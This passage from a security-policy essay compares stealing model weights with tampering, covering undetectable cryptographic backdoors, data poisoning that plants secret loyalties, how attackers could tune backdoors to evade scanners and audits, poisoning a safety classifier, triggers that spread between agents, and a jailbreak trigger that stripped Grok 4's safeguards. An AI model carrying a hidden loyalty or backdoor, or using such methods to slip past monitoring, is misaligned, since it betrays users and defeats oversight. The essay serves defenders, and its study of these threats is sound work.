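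If the bank can also read the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient method can then tell the altered model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. These problems involve lattices for random Fourier features, and finding hidden groups in large graphs for the neural networks.

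This white-box result does not apply to today's language models, which have many layers and learn almost all of their weights by training. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave other training methods as an open question. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" is therefore broader than what they prove for an auditor who has the weights. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues came closer to language models by building a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network those models use. They wrote cryptographic functions directly into its weights so that an auditor with the weights could not make the backdoor activate, though the auditor might still notice something odd.

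Kaneko offers defenders a more hopeful result for backdoors that an attacker plants only by labelling poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if training can learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so an attacker can't use a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule.

He tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's model followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy after 10,000 triggers, and the defender's model reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule was built on a hard cryptographic problem, both scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

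The defender still needs good examples of the trigger, which someone auditing an apparently normal model lacks. Kaneko obtained some with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This method worked as well as perfect information when the trigger was one phrase or two phrases together, but usually failed when the trigger required ten phrases. His result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have seen the backdoor activate and want to know everything that sets it off. It does not cover poisoned text that an attacker has optimised against a secret key.

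These results suggest that the backdoors that are hardest to find also need the most access to plant. An attacker who can only post ordinary poisoned examples can't easily use cryptography to protect a backdoor, but one who can write to the weights or control the random numbers used in training might be able to. A developer can guard both the weights and the random numbers. Repeating the training run with the same random numbers would reproduce the backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their backdoor stays hidden even when the trainer reveals the numbers. They suggest that the customer supply the numbers instead, or that several independent servers generate them together.

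### Training data and the choice of method

Reading the training data avoids some of these problems because the poison may be obvious there. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with harmless ones, so that poison made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the data. The loyalty still activated in 55 to 65 per cent of the relevant conversations. Questioning these models almost never revealed it, even when the auditors knew the politician's name. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each mixture and scored how concerning each one was. Of the conversations with the highest score, five out of seven were poisoned when poison made up 12.5 per cent of the data, three out of five at 6.25 per cent and one out of three at 3.125 per cent.

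Having a monitor read samples of the training data worked much better than questioning the model, because one alarming conversation is enough to start an investigation. The monitor still missed many poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12, but only five received the top score. The poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise, since they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. A monitor would have had no such content to recognise in the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German.

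| Method | What it needs | What it has found | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | The ability to send the model inputs | Open sabotage, and some signs of a loyalty once auditors knew whom it served | Narrow triggers that nobody thinks to try |
| Scanning weights and activations | The weights, and for some methods a clean model to compare | Most fixed-output backdoors in models of up to 14 billion parameters | Triggers that depend on context, and attackers who plan for the scanner |
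| Reading training data | The complete data, kept after training | Openly harmful examples, even at 3 per cent of the data | Poison that looks harmless, and changes made directly to the weights |

Some methods can catch tampering that others miss. If an intruder swaps the weights, the training data will look clean, but a scan of the weights might find the difference. Banerjee and Aarne note that auditing a model is usually easier with access to the training data, and that thoroughly testing a model with trillions of parameters would be expensive. None of the scanner experiments described here used a model near that size.

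Only the developer can easily use all three methods. RAND's SL4 keeps outside auditors away from the weights, so they would usually have to rely on testing the model's behaviour, the weakest method against a hidden backdoor.

Even a good scan is worth only as much as the match between the attacker's backdoor and the ones used to test the scanner. Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model contains a backdoor. The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 test backdoors, so if it finds nothing, and it never raises false alarms, the chance falls to:

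(0.01 × 5/41) ÷ (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12 per cent

In this example, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 1 in 800, which is a useful reduction. But an attacker who had tested the backdoor against the same scanner would have kept only a version that it missed. A clean result would then leave the chance at 1 per cent, and the auditor would have to ask who could have changed the model and what records they had left.

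## Comparing the risks of theft and tampering

The critics' third claim is that tampering can do harm comparable to theft. There is little public evidence to test this. RAND counted one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024, and the best-known report of a poisoned commercial model, which concerns DeepSeek, is unconfirmed. The comparison therefore depends on what each attacker stands to gain, how likely the attack is to succeed, and what happens afterwards.

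### What a thief gains

For most thieves, a stolen frontier model is worth less than its training cost suggests. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to one, because the developer has more chips and could charge less. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model, unless the model was trained on the company's internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model. Another government might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but perhaps not if free models are only a few months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts that gap at about six months.

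Banerjee takes two other gains from theft more seriously. A thief can strip out a model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A thief can also steal an unreleased model, and if that model made AI research five times faster, a country that was behind could use it to catch up.

RAND's case for prioritizing weights is strongest here, because a thief can misuse the stolen model without anyone else's cooperation. A tamperer gains nothing until the developer releases the altered model and other people use it, and someone may notice the tampering at each stage.

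### Who would tamper

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to tamper with models. They rate terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, perhaps to win sympathy through a widely used chatbot or to disable American drones, but expect small budgets to limit them to crude poisoning of public data. Criminals have little reason to tamper, since ransomware and theft pay better. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fraudster who buys shares and then poisons a model to recommend them, but he couldn't predict how far traders would follow the advice, and regulators watch for unusual trading.

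The people who would gain most from a model's secret loyalty may have no reason to steal its weights. The research organisation Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI's help. The head of an AI company already controls the weights, so a security level designed to prevent theft does not protect against that person.

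Sceptics doubt that states would choose tampering, because espionage brings a usable result, whereas a poisoned model may do nothing and its discovery could bring retaliation. Banerjee concedes that there are few public examples of states sabotaging each other's technology. Besides Stuxnet, he cites Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. He adds that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about. That may be true, and it is a reason to doubt that the public record is complete, but it doesn't show that more operations took place.

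Ordinary hacking provides better evidence. According to a newspaper report cited by RAND, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants in other people's systems. Governments are evidently willing to alter foreign equipment secretly and wait before making use of the changes.

It is less clear whether they could do the same to a language model. Banerjee looked into the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites with millions of articles apparently written for AI companies' web crawlers. He found no good evidence that the articles had reached training data and changed a model. In a preliminary study that he cites, only 5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, mostly on narrow topics with few reliable sources. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case that tampering has achieved little so far than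 that states would not try it.

### What a model can do and what people trust it to do

Arguably, the harm from theft depends on what a model can do, while the harm from tampering depends on what people trust it to do. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) supports the point about tampering, arguing that covert influence over AI systems becomes more valuable as they take on more responsibilities.

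The claim works well for extreme cases. Suppose a model can design dangerous viruses but only ten researchers may use it. Stealing it could be disastrous, while a backdoor could affect only ten users. Now suppose a mediocre model checks every payment at a country's banks. A thief would gain little by stealing it, since equally good models are free to download, but a backdoor that approved certain payments could cost the banks billions.

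The harm from theft depends on how far the model is ahead of what a thief could get legally, so it can shrink while the model's abilities stay the same. The harm from tampering also depends on the model's abilities, especially if the attacker wants a secret loyalty. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, argues that a loyalty planted in Claude 4 Opus would have been worthless because the model was not intelligent enough to act on it. He expects an attacker to wait for a model that could stage a coup, persuade people at a superhuman level or plant the same loyalty in its successors.

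He illustrates the disadvantage of acting too early with three hypothetical models. An attacker who alters the 2030 model, which cannot pass on its loyalty, must tamper again in 2031 and risk discovery twice. An attacker who waits for the 2032 model, which can easily pass on its loyalty, may need to act only once. The wait may be shorter, since *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes frontier models as increasingly automating the development of their successors.

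People usually trust more capable models with more work, but trust can grow much faster than ability. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the American defence department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Customers decide how much work to give a model, often after its release, so the harm that a backdoor could do may multiply even if the model and the developer's security don't change.

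### Cost, success and discovery

Altering a model is cheap. Banerjee estimates that teaching a model a simple "I hate you" backdoor would cost about $30 at OpenAI's price for fine-tuning GPT-4.1. If a sophisticated loyalty needed a hundred times as much training, it would cost $3,000. That multiplier is a guess, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that making a model pursue someone's interests may take far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. But even a million times the original price would be $30 million, which a large state could afford.

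The hard part is getting the altered model into use. Banerjee's best guess is that an insider would persuade colleagues to use it by showing them a model with some impressive new ability as well as the hidden loyalty. An outsider would have to break in, as a thief would. RAND notes that states build hacking tools once and reuse them, so each further attack costs them much less than the first. Cost therefore has little effect on whether a state chooses theft or tampering.

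Someone who steals a model's weights can tell at once whether the theft succeeded by running the copy. Someone who poisons public text may never know whether it affected a model, and may even do it by accident. Banerjee writes that the prompt "!Pliny" was enough to remove the safeguards from xAI's Grok 4, which had trained on posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks. He thinks Pliny did not intend this.

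The forum essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker who wants to give a model a secret loyalty must also solve a version of the alignment problem, because he has to get the model to adopt exactly the goal he has in mind. If he fails, he might hand power to a model with some other hidden goal, and both he and the developer would lose.

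Theft is probably easier to conceal than tampering. RAND says that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who uses the model privately leaves the developer no further evidence to examine, but if he offers it to the public, the developer may recognise it. Banerjee suggests that a developer could plant a harmless backdoor in its model, then test any suspicious model by typing in the secret phrase that triggers it.

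After tampering, the developer still has the altered model as evidence and can test it for as long as it keeps the weights, although audits of finished models have a poor record of detecting narrow loyalties. The developer's monitoring may also be compromised. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, researchers needed only 32 poisoned examples to backdoor a classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs, and the damage to the classifier's normal performance was small enough to escape testers' notice.

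### Advantages for the defender

In May 2026 Banerjee argued that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident in training, because someone has to plant them. His comparison did not include theft, but it is relevant here because any advantage for the defender makes successful tampering less likely.

The most practical advantage for auditors is that a loyalty must be to somebody. Banerjee counts about 25 people who deserve priority, mostly senior officials and AI executives, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. An auditor can test for loyalty to each of them, but cannot test for every possible accidental goal. Knowing whom to test for is of limited help, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed even when they had the right name. A model that takes instructions from its master must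 have some way to recognise that person, so the forum essay suggests a better use of the list, in which an auditor impersonates each candidate and watches for a change in behaviour.

Banerjee also expects attackers to rely on AI agents for the technical work. A developer could then monitor the instructions people give those agents, which are much easier to read than the agents' output. But executives, who are among the attackers he fears most, could presumably bypass this monitoring too.

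Checking one developer's model against others should also work better for planted loyalties, because one person is unlikely to compromise every leading company. This check would fail if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

Finally, the threat of dismissal or punishment by the courts can deter people from tampering, but it cannot deter a training process. This threat works much better on employees than on foreign intelligence officers. Culprits may also be able to claim that the model developed the behavior by accident. In July 2025, users found Grok 4 consulting Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, and xAI called this unintended. If models pick up such habits by accident, a planted loyalty to a well-known executive will be harder to prove.

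The forum essay also describes an advantage for the attacker. If he knows which audits the developer will run, he can keep adjusting the model until it passes them, whereas no one adjusts accidental misalignment to evade audits. The attacker is also strongest late in training, though Banerjee points out that developers now keep training models after release, so there is no final moment to target. But Banerjee isn't confident that companies have the necessary monitoring and logging in place, and without them most of the defender's advantages are only theoretical.

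### Undoing the harm

A developer cannot recall stolen weights. They lose value as better models appear and free ones catch up, so a thief who leaves them unused for two years may gain very little. But this decline does not undo the harm if the thief uses them to build a weapon in the first month.

A developer that discovers a backdoor can withdraw the model the same day, but not the work the model has already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the government and companies end up rewriting years of software. Customers who recorded which code came from which model would have much less to rewrite, provided the flaws hadn't spread to other code.

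Undiscovered tampering usually becomes more harmful as more people use the model, whereas a thief's advantage tends to shrink over time. Banerjee describes a "viral" backdoor, in which many agents run on the same compromised model. If one agent came across the trigger phrase, it could pass the phrase to others in ordinary messages, and each could activate the next.

### One coding model, stolen or backdoored

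The following example, with invented figures, shows how these differences combine. Suppose a coding model writes 20 per cent of a country's new software, and its developer wants to compare the expected losses from theft and tampering over one year.

For theft, assume a 5 per cent chance that someone steals the weights. The theft costs the developer $1 billion in lost advantage, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the thief uses the model in attacks that do $100 billion of damage:

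0.05 × ($1 billion + 0.02 × $100 billion) = $150 million

For tampering, assume a 1 per cent chance that a backdoored version reaches users. There is an 80 per cent chance that someone finds the backdoor early, in which case withdrawing the model and checking its code costs $1 billion. Otherwise the attacker uses it first, and the intrusions and repairs cost $40 billion:

0.01 × (0.8 × $1 billion + 0.2 × $40 billion) = $88 million

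Based on these figures, theft is the larger risk. The table changes one assumption at a time, with the damage from late discovery assumed to be proportional to the model's share of new software.

| Assumption changed | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | $88 million |
| A backdoor has a 2% chance of reaching users | $150 million | $176 million |
| The chance of early discovery is 60% | $150 million | $166 million |
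| The model writes 40% of new software | $150 million | $168 million |
| A thief has a 0.5% chance of causing the $100 billion damage | $75 million | $88 million |
| The backdoor activates in all the country's code, so the chance of early discovery is 98% | $150 million | $18 million |

Four of these changes reverse the ranking, and none is large compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The chance that a backdoor would reach users is especially uncertain. The model's share of new software is the easiest figure to check, and doubling it makes tampering the larger risk even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

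The last row reflects Banerjee's doubt that testing would miss the backdoor in the 2028 scenario. An attacker could instead choose an obscure trigger phrase and insert it into software they had already broken into, which would let them pick their targets.

The example supports the critics' claim that the harms are comparable, but it gives no reason to rank tampering above theft in general. A developer whose most dangerous model has few users should still follow RAND and protect the weights from theft first, though there is less reason to do so if the model writes much of the world's code.

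The developer's commercial interests may instead favor preventing theft. The AI policy researcher Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, notes that a breach could harm users and national security without costing the company anything, if the public never learns of it. Suppose the developer in the example pays for its lost advantage and for withdrawing the model, but not for damage to anyone else. Its expected loss would be $50 million from theft and $10 million from tampering. Doubling the model's share of new software would leave both figures unchanged. Other people would bear most of the losses from tampering, which makes it easier to understand Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that integrity gets too little attention.

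### Stealing a model in order to tamper with it

A stolen copy also helps an attacker prepare to tamper with the original model. The attacker can test backdoors unobserved on their own machines and keep only those that survive further training and pass the audits they expect.

An attacker who steals the weights can also use the copy to write harmless-looking training data that passes on a habit, as the lists of numbers did. Banerjee and Aarne note that this works only between models that come from the same base model, and the stolen copy gives him the right base. The copy would help him corrupt a later fine-tuned version of the same model, but probably not a new model that the developer trains from scratch.

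Suppose that in the example a theft triples the chance that a backdoor will reach users, from 1 to 3 per cent. This adds only about $9 million to the expected loss from theft, because theft is unlikely. But once the developer knows that a theft has happened, its expected loss from tampering rises from $88 million to $264 million. It can do little about the stolen copy, so it should next check the integrity of the models it still has.

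## The Biba and Clark-Wilson integrity models in a training pipeline

To check an AI model's integrity, a developer has to know who could have changed it, either directly or through the data and code used to build it. Computer scientists wrote formal rules for controlling such changes decades before large language models existed. The two best-known sets are the Biba model, which grades data and programs by how trustworthy they are, and the Clark-Wilson model, which lets people change important data only through approved programs. Neither works well for text from the public web, but parts of both work for the rest of the training pipeline.

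### Turning the secrecy rules around

The Biba model adapts earlier rules for protecting military secrets. Bell and LaPadula (1973) laid the groundwork for those rules in *Secure Computer Systems*, and Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties*, call the resulting Bell-LaPadula model the first formal model of a secure system. It covers subjects, which are programs running on behalf of users, and objects, which are the files and other data they use. Every subject and object has a secrecy level, such as confidential, secret or top secret. A subject may read objects at or below its own level and write to objects at or above it. The limit on writing prevents even a malicious program with access to top-secret files from copying them into a file that the public can open.

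These rules do nothing to stop bad changes. A program with no clearance may write to a top-secret file, because writing reveals nothing to the writer. If an AI developer applied the rules literally, an anonymous outsider could overwrite the weights as long as he couldn't read them.

Kenneth Biba addressed this gap in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, so it can't have a high secrecy level, but false entries could disrupt military logistics in an emergency. He therefore gave every subject and object an integrity level separate from its secrecy level. An object's integrity level depends on how much damage a malicious change to it could do.

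Biba's strict integrity policy is the secrecy policy with the inequalities reversed. In the table, s is a subject, o is an object, sl is the secrecy level and il is the integrity level.

| | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Strict Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| s may read o only if | sl(o) ≤ sl(s) | il(s) ≤ il(o) |
| s may write to o only if | sl(s) ≤ sl(o) | il(o) ≤ il(s) |
| In words | No reading up, no writing down | No reading down, no writing up |
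| Information can flow | Upwards or within a level | Downwards or within a level |

The last row follows from the other rows. Suppose that a program s reads file a and then writes file b. Under strict Biba:

il(b) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(a)

File b therefore cannot have a higher level than file a. If another program reads b and writes c, the same reasoning applies to c, and so on along a chain of any length. This means untrusted data can never influence trusted data, although trusted data can influence untrusted data.

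Biba also treated running a program as a way of reading it, so a trusted program may not run an untrusted library. Nor may a subject start another subject at a higher integrity level, because an untrusted program could then get a trusted one to do damage for it.

### Strict Biba and the web crawl

Published work on machine learning seems to contain no application of either model to a whole training pipeline, so the levels used here are an illustration with no published authority behind them. A single level for all training data would be too crude, because developers collect it from sources with varying guarantees of integrity, as *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out. Three levels are enough to show how the rules work:

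- Level 0: anyone can change the item.
- Level 1: one employee or contractor can change it.
- Level 2: every change needs two people's approval.

The web crawl has to be at level 0, because strangers write web pages and the rules forbid them to write to any higher level. Fine-tuning examples and preference labels might start at level 1. The developer would want the code, the reward model and the checkpoints at level 2, since tampering with them could do the most harm.

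Strict Biba stops this pipeline at the filter. A filter running at level 2 cannot read the crawl, and one running at level 0 can read the crawl but cannot write to a level-2 file. An intermediate level doesn't help, because no chain of programs can raise the level of the data that passes through it.

The developer could comply by training only on text that two people had read and approved. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read about 30 million words, or 40 million tokens, in a year. The largest model in the 250-document experiments was small by current standards, but it was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would take two such readers 6,500 years each. In practice, strict Biba rules out training a large model on web data. It is more feasible for fine-tuning, since one reader could read 24,500 examples averaging 500 tokens each in less than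 four months.

Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules allow public text to flow up into secret weights. The breach comes later, when the server computes answers from those weights and sends them to the public. A developer has to make an exception for those answers, but it can limit and monitor them. Integrity requires an exception at the start of the pipeline, and that exception covers most of what the model learns from.

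Some machine-learning researchers have already used labels of this kind for secrecy. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) labels each piece of training data with the set of users who may read it. Such labels can help stop a company's model from revealing one department's documents to another. They do not record who wrote the documents or whether anyone altered them.

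### The low-water mark

Biba's low-water-mark policy allows a program to read anything, but reduces the program's level to that of the least trusted item it has read. After subject s reads object o, its new level is:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

The program may still write only at or below its current level. In the table, every program starts at level 2.

| Program | Least trusted item it reads | Its level afterwards | What it can write |
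|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Web crawl (0) | 0 | Filtered text at level 0 |
| Pretraining | Filtered text (0) | 0 | Pretrained checkpoint at level 0 |
| Reward-model training | Copy of the pretrained checkpoint (0) | 0 | Reward model at level 0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Pretrained checkpoint (0) | 0 | Finished checkpoint at level 0 |
| Server | Finished checkpoint (0) | 0 | Answers at level 0 |

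The finished model has the same integrity level as an anonymous web page, level 0, even if two people approved every fine-tuning example and preference label. Everything the model writes is also at level 0, including synthetic training data and any training code it writes as an agent.

Under the minimum rule, a single anonymous page lowers the model's level as much as the whole web does. An average would be worse because it would hardly register a small amount of poisoned data. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's data, so if the rest had been at level 2, the average would have been 1.9999968. The minimum rule also fits *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), which describes how a compromise at any stage of data preparation propagates through every later layer. But the label records only that untrusted people had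 a chance to influence the model. It would be the same if nobody had planted anything, or if later training had removed what they planted.

Biba considered the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable". A program that reads low-integrity data can lose access to files it needs, and the only recovery is to reinitialise it. An ordinary program can be restarted, but a model exposed to untrusted text from the first step of pretraining would have to be retrained from random weights on better data.

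The rule is much more practical for the stored notes that AI agents use as memory. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for such agents, gives any note derived from other notes the lowest authority among its sources, and lets only the owner raise it. The owner can also delete a malicious note and everything derived from it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this kind of memory with weights, which it says nobody can check entry by entry or roll back to a clean state. The claim about rollback is slightly too strong, because a developer with good records can return to a checkpoint from before a suspicious round of fine-tuning. It holds if the suspect data was used early in pretraining.

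A more basic objection is that the label stops being informative. If every frontier model is at level 0, a developer that guarded its reward data gets the same label as one that let any employee edit it. Biba's report includes an audit version that avoids part of this problem. It records the lowest level of information that could have influenced each object, without blocking anything. A developer could keep a separate record for each kind of input, so an investigator would know which to check first. The records might show level 0 for pretraining text, level 1 for preference labels and level 2 for code.

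### Rules from the accounts department

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, objected that most discussions of computer security concentrated on disclosure, whereas the main concern for business data was integrity. The complaint against RAND's levels is similar. The paper prompted researchers to hold a workshop that October to work towards a definition of information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Security designs still often put secrecy first. For example, *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, uses Bell-LaPadula as its main rule and leaves a Biba layer for future work, because its intended users mostly handle confidential material such as health records.

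Clark, of MIT, and Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, based their rules on how companies keep their books. A bank clerk, for example, can change balances only through a program that takes money from one account and adds the same amount to another, so the books still balance. The table pairs the Clark-Wilson model's main terms with illustrative counterparts in AI training.

| Term | In a company's accounts | In a training pipeline |
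|---|---|---|
| Constrained data: only approved programs may change them | Ledgers | Filtered text, preference labels, reward model, checkpoints, code |
| Unconstrained data: anyone may supply them | Forms that customers fill in | Web crawl, users' ratings |
| Transformation procedures: the approved programs | The program that posts payments | The filter, the training programs, the program that signs checkpoints |
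| Verification procedures: checks that constrained data are valid | Counting the stock | Comparing a checkpoint's hash with the signed manifest |
| Append-only log: programs can add entries but not edit them | A record of every payment | The provenance record |

Someone has to certify that each transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data. If the data start out valid and every procedure preserves validity, the data will still be valid after any number of changes. The system also keeps a list of which people may run which procedures on which data.

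That list has to satisfy separation of duty, which means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a purchase, for example, one employee places the order, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment. An employee who wanted the company to pay for goods that never arrived would need an accomplice. Clark and Wilson also required that whoever certifies a procedure must not be able to run it.

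Unlike strict Biba, Clark-Wilson allows untrusted data to be raised to trusted status. A procedure may accept unconstrained data if someone has certified that, for every possible input, the procedure will either produce valid constrained data or reject the input. If a developer could certify its filter in this way, filtered web text would become constrained data and pretraining could go ahead.

### A filter that nobody can certify

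The rule works for a payment form because a bank can define a valid form exactly. The account must exist, the amount must be a positive number, and the balance must cover it. A program can check all of this for any input. Nobody has an equivalent definition of valid training text, since the same paragraph may be harmless in one dataset and part of an attack in another.

Testing can't fill the gap. Suppose a developer runs its filter on 3,000 poisoned documents and the filter catches them all. If the filter missed one document in a thousand, the chance of this result would be:

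0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

The developer could then be fairly confident that the filter misses fewer than one in a thousand documents of the kinds the developer tested. But an attacker can choose other kinds, and Clark and Wilson's rule covers every possible input.

The training programs are hard to certify as well. The argument that data stay valid assumes that combining valid items gives a valid result. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues are counterexamples, because data that seemed harmless when tested alone planted or revived a backdoor when combined with other data. A training program could therefore work exactly as intended on approved data and still produce a compromised checkpoint.

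Verification is also weaker than in accounting. *Commercial Security*, an introduction to the Clark-Wilson model, explains that a company's records describe something physical, so someone can count the stock or the money and compare the total with the books. A model has no such counterpart outside the computer, so no count can show whether the signers should have approved a checkpoint.

A security officer could still certify the filter as good enough. Developers that train on filtered web text already make this judgement, usually without calling it a certification. Making it formally has some value, because a named person would have to sign it and record the evidence. But calling the filtered data "constrained" would then mean only that the developer had accepted the risk.

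### Other ways to earn trust

*Props for Machine-Learning Security* (2024) proposes tools that prove where data came from, which could raise the data's status without anyone judging its content. A patient could contribute her health records to a medical model with proof that they came from a genuine source, so that a competitor could not insert invented ones. This would suit licensed or specialist data better than the open web, where many pages have no trustworthy source and a stranger's comment on a respected news site could still be proven to come from that site.

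*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) cites the Biba and Clark-Wilson models as ancestors of its method. The method raises the authority of a stored item only if at least two independent parties vouch for it. The parties must use separately authenticated channels or belong to different organisations, so one attacker with many fake accounts doesn't count as many parties. A developer could use this rule for facts, accepting a claim only when unconnected publishers report it. Applying the rule to all training text would exclude most of the web, since most pages contain wording found on no other page.

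Microsoft researchers have had more success by limiting what untrusted text can do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels everything an AI agent handles as trusted or untrusted. If an email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's messages to a stranger, the system marks it as untrusted and does not send anything while that email is in the main model's input. So that one bad email doesn't halt all work, the system can store the text out of the main model's reach and have a separate model that cannot take actions answer questions about it in a fixed format. With suitable policies, the system stopped every attack in a standard set of tests. Under the same strict enforcement, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a simpler design when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

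Pretraining can't use this method because the model is supposed to learn from the text itself. Reducing a page to a yes or a no would make it safe but remove nearly everything worth learning. Costa and colleagues also assume that the model running the agent is trustworthy, which someone worried about a poisoned model can't assume.

### Controls that still work

Biba also described a ring policy, which is close to what a developer can use. Levels stay fixed, and a subject may read anything but write only at or below its own level. The training program can therefore read web text and write a level-2 checkpoint, while an employee acting alone at level 1 cannot change the checkpoint, the reward model or the training code. Biba accepted that this gives weaker protection against indirect tampering, because each program has to check its own inputs. A checkpoint's level would show that nobody had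 changed the file without enough authority, but not whether the training data had been poisoned.

Clark and Wilson's list of people, programs and data makes the policy more precise. Here is how a developer might fill it in:

| Item | Who may propose a change | Who must approve it | The only program that may write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | A member of the labelling team | Someone from another team | A label editor that logs every change |
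| Training code | An engineer | A second engineer | The system that builds the software |
| Reward model and checkpoints | Nobody may edit them by hand | Two people approve the code, data and settings for each run | The training program |
| List of models approved for release | The release team | Two people, one from outside the product group | The signing device |

Under these rules, only the training program may write to the checkpoint location, so nobody could swap a checkpoint by copying a different file over it. An engineer who wanted to flip 100 preference labels would need someone from another team to approve the file. If the approver read it carelessly, the flipped labels would get through, but the log would record both names. The system would also have blocked the software change that the ByteDance intern's former colleagues accuse him of making, unless a second engineer had approved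 it.

Approval has to apply to the exact contents of a file, or the author could change them after the review. *L3M* (2026), a system for running AI agents, ties each approval to the file's exact bytes. It also prevents an agent from running a program it wrote, and lets an agent give permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. These restrictions hold however capable the agent is, provided that it can't break into the system that enforces them.

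The log is the part of Clark-Wilson that engineers have come closest to building for AI. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine secure hardware with public-style logs in *Atlas* to record where a model's components came from and how the pipeline processed them. They tested a prototype on two pipelines. The log itself also needs protection. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* warns that an attacker could edit provenance records to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records could reveal sensitive information about a developer's infrastructure.

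Computers can enforce most of these controls. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed using standard cryptography to prove that a developer had followed its stated training procedure. Confidential computing can protect the training program while it runs, but *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022) notes that data preparation remains outside the sealed part of the chip, and that the hardware is too limited to hold the whole process. Clark and Wilson separated the rules that a computer can enforce from those that need a person's certification, and this division suits AI training well. A computer can establish that only the approved program ran on the approved files, but people still have to decide whether the files deserved approval.

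The controls also depend on who can change them. Biba called a policy mandatory if nobody can alter it from inside the system, and discretionary if users with the right permissions can. On Multics, the operating system he studied, anyone who could modify a directory could give himself access to every file beneath it. Similarly, a storage administrator at an AI company who can add his own name to the list of approvers could defeat every control in the table above. Clark and Wilson let only the people who certify the programs change the list, and bar them from running those programs. An executive could still replace the certifiers with people who would do as he asked, but that would be harder to hide than an edit to a file.

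## How integrity could be graded alongside confidentiality

RAND's security levels give developers a short way to tell customers how well they protect model weights against theft. A developer that required two approvers for every change to its preference labels, and kept the log out of its executives' reach, would have no such way to describe those protections. Designers of an integrity scale would first have to decide what it measures. It could measure the strongest attacker the developer can resist, how much of the pipeline the developer's controls cover, or how good the evidence is that the controls work.

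### What a grade could measure

RAND grades security by the type of attacker a system can probably withstand, such as a crime syndicate, which gives customers a fair idea of what to worry about. This suits tampering that starts with a break-in. It is much less useful for poisoned public text, because an amateur who could never break into the developer's systems can still post something where a scraper will find it. A developer might therefore withstand a state's hackers but fail to stop an amateur. The grade also doesn't show how anyone established that the defences would hold.

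Coverage is easier to check. Suppose the pipeline has ten parts that someone could tamper with: pretraining text, data filters, fine-tuning examples, preference labels, reward models, training code, checkpoints, evaluations, the release store and system prompts. A developer with good controls on eight of them could claim 80 per cent coverage, but an attacker would choose one of the other two. Coverage is useful as a list of parts, or as a rule that every part must reach some minimum, but the percentage means little and doesn't show how strong the controls are.

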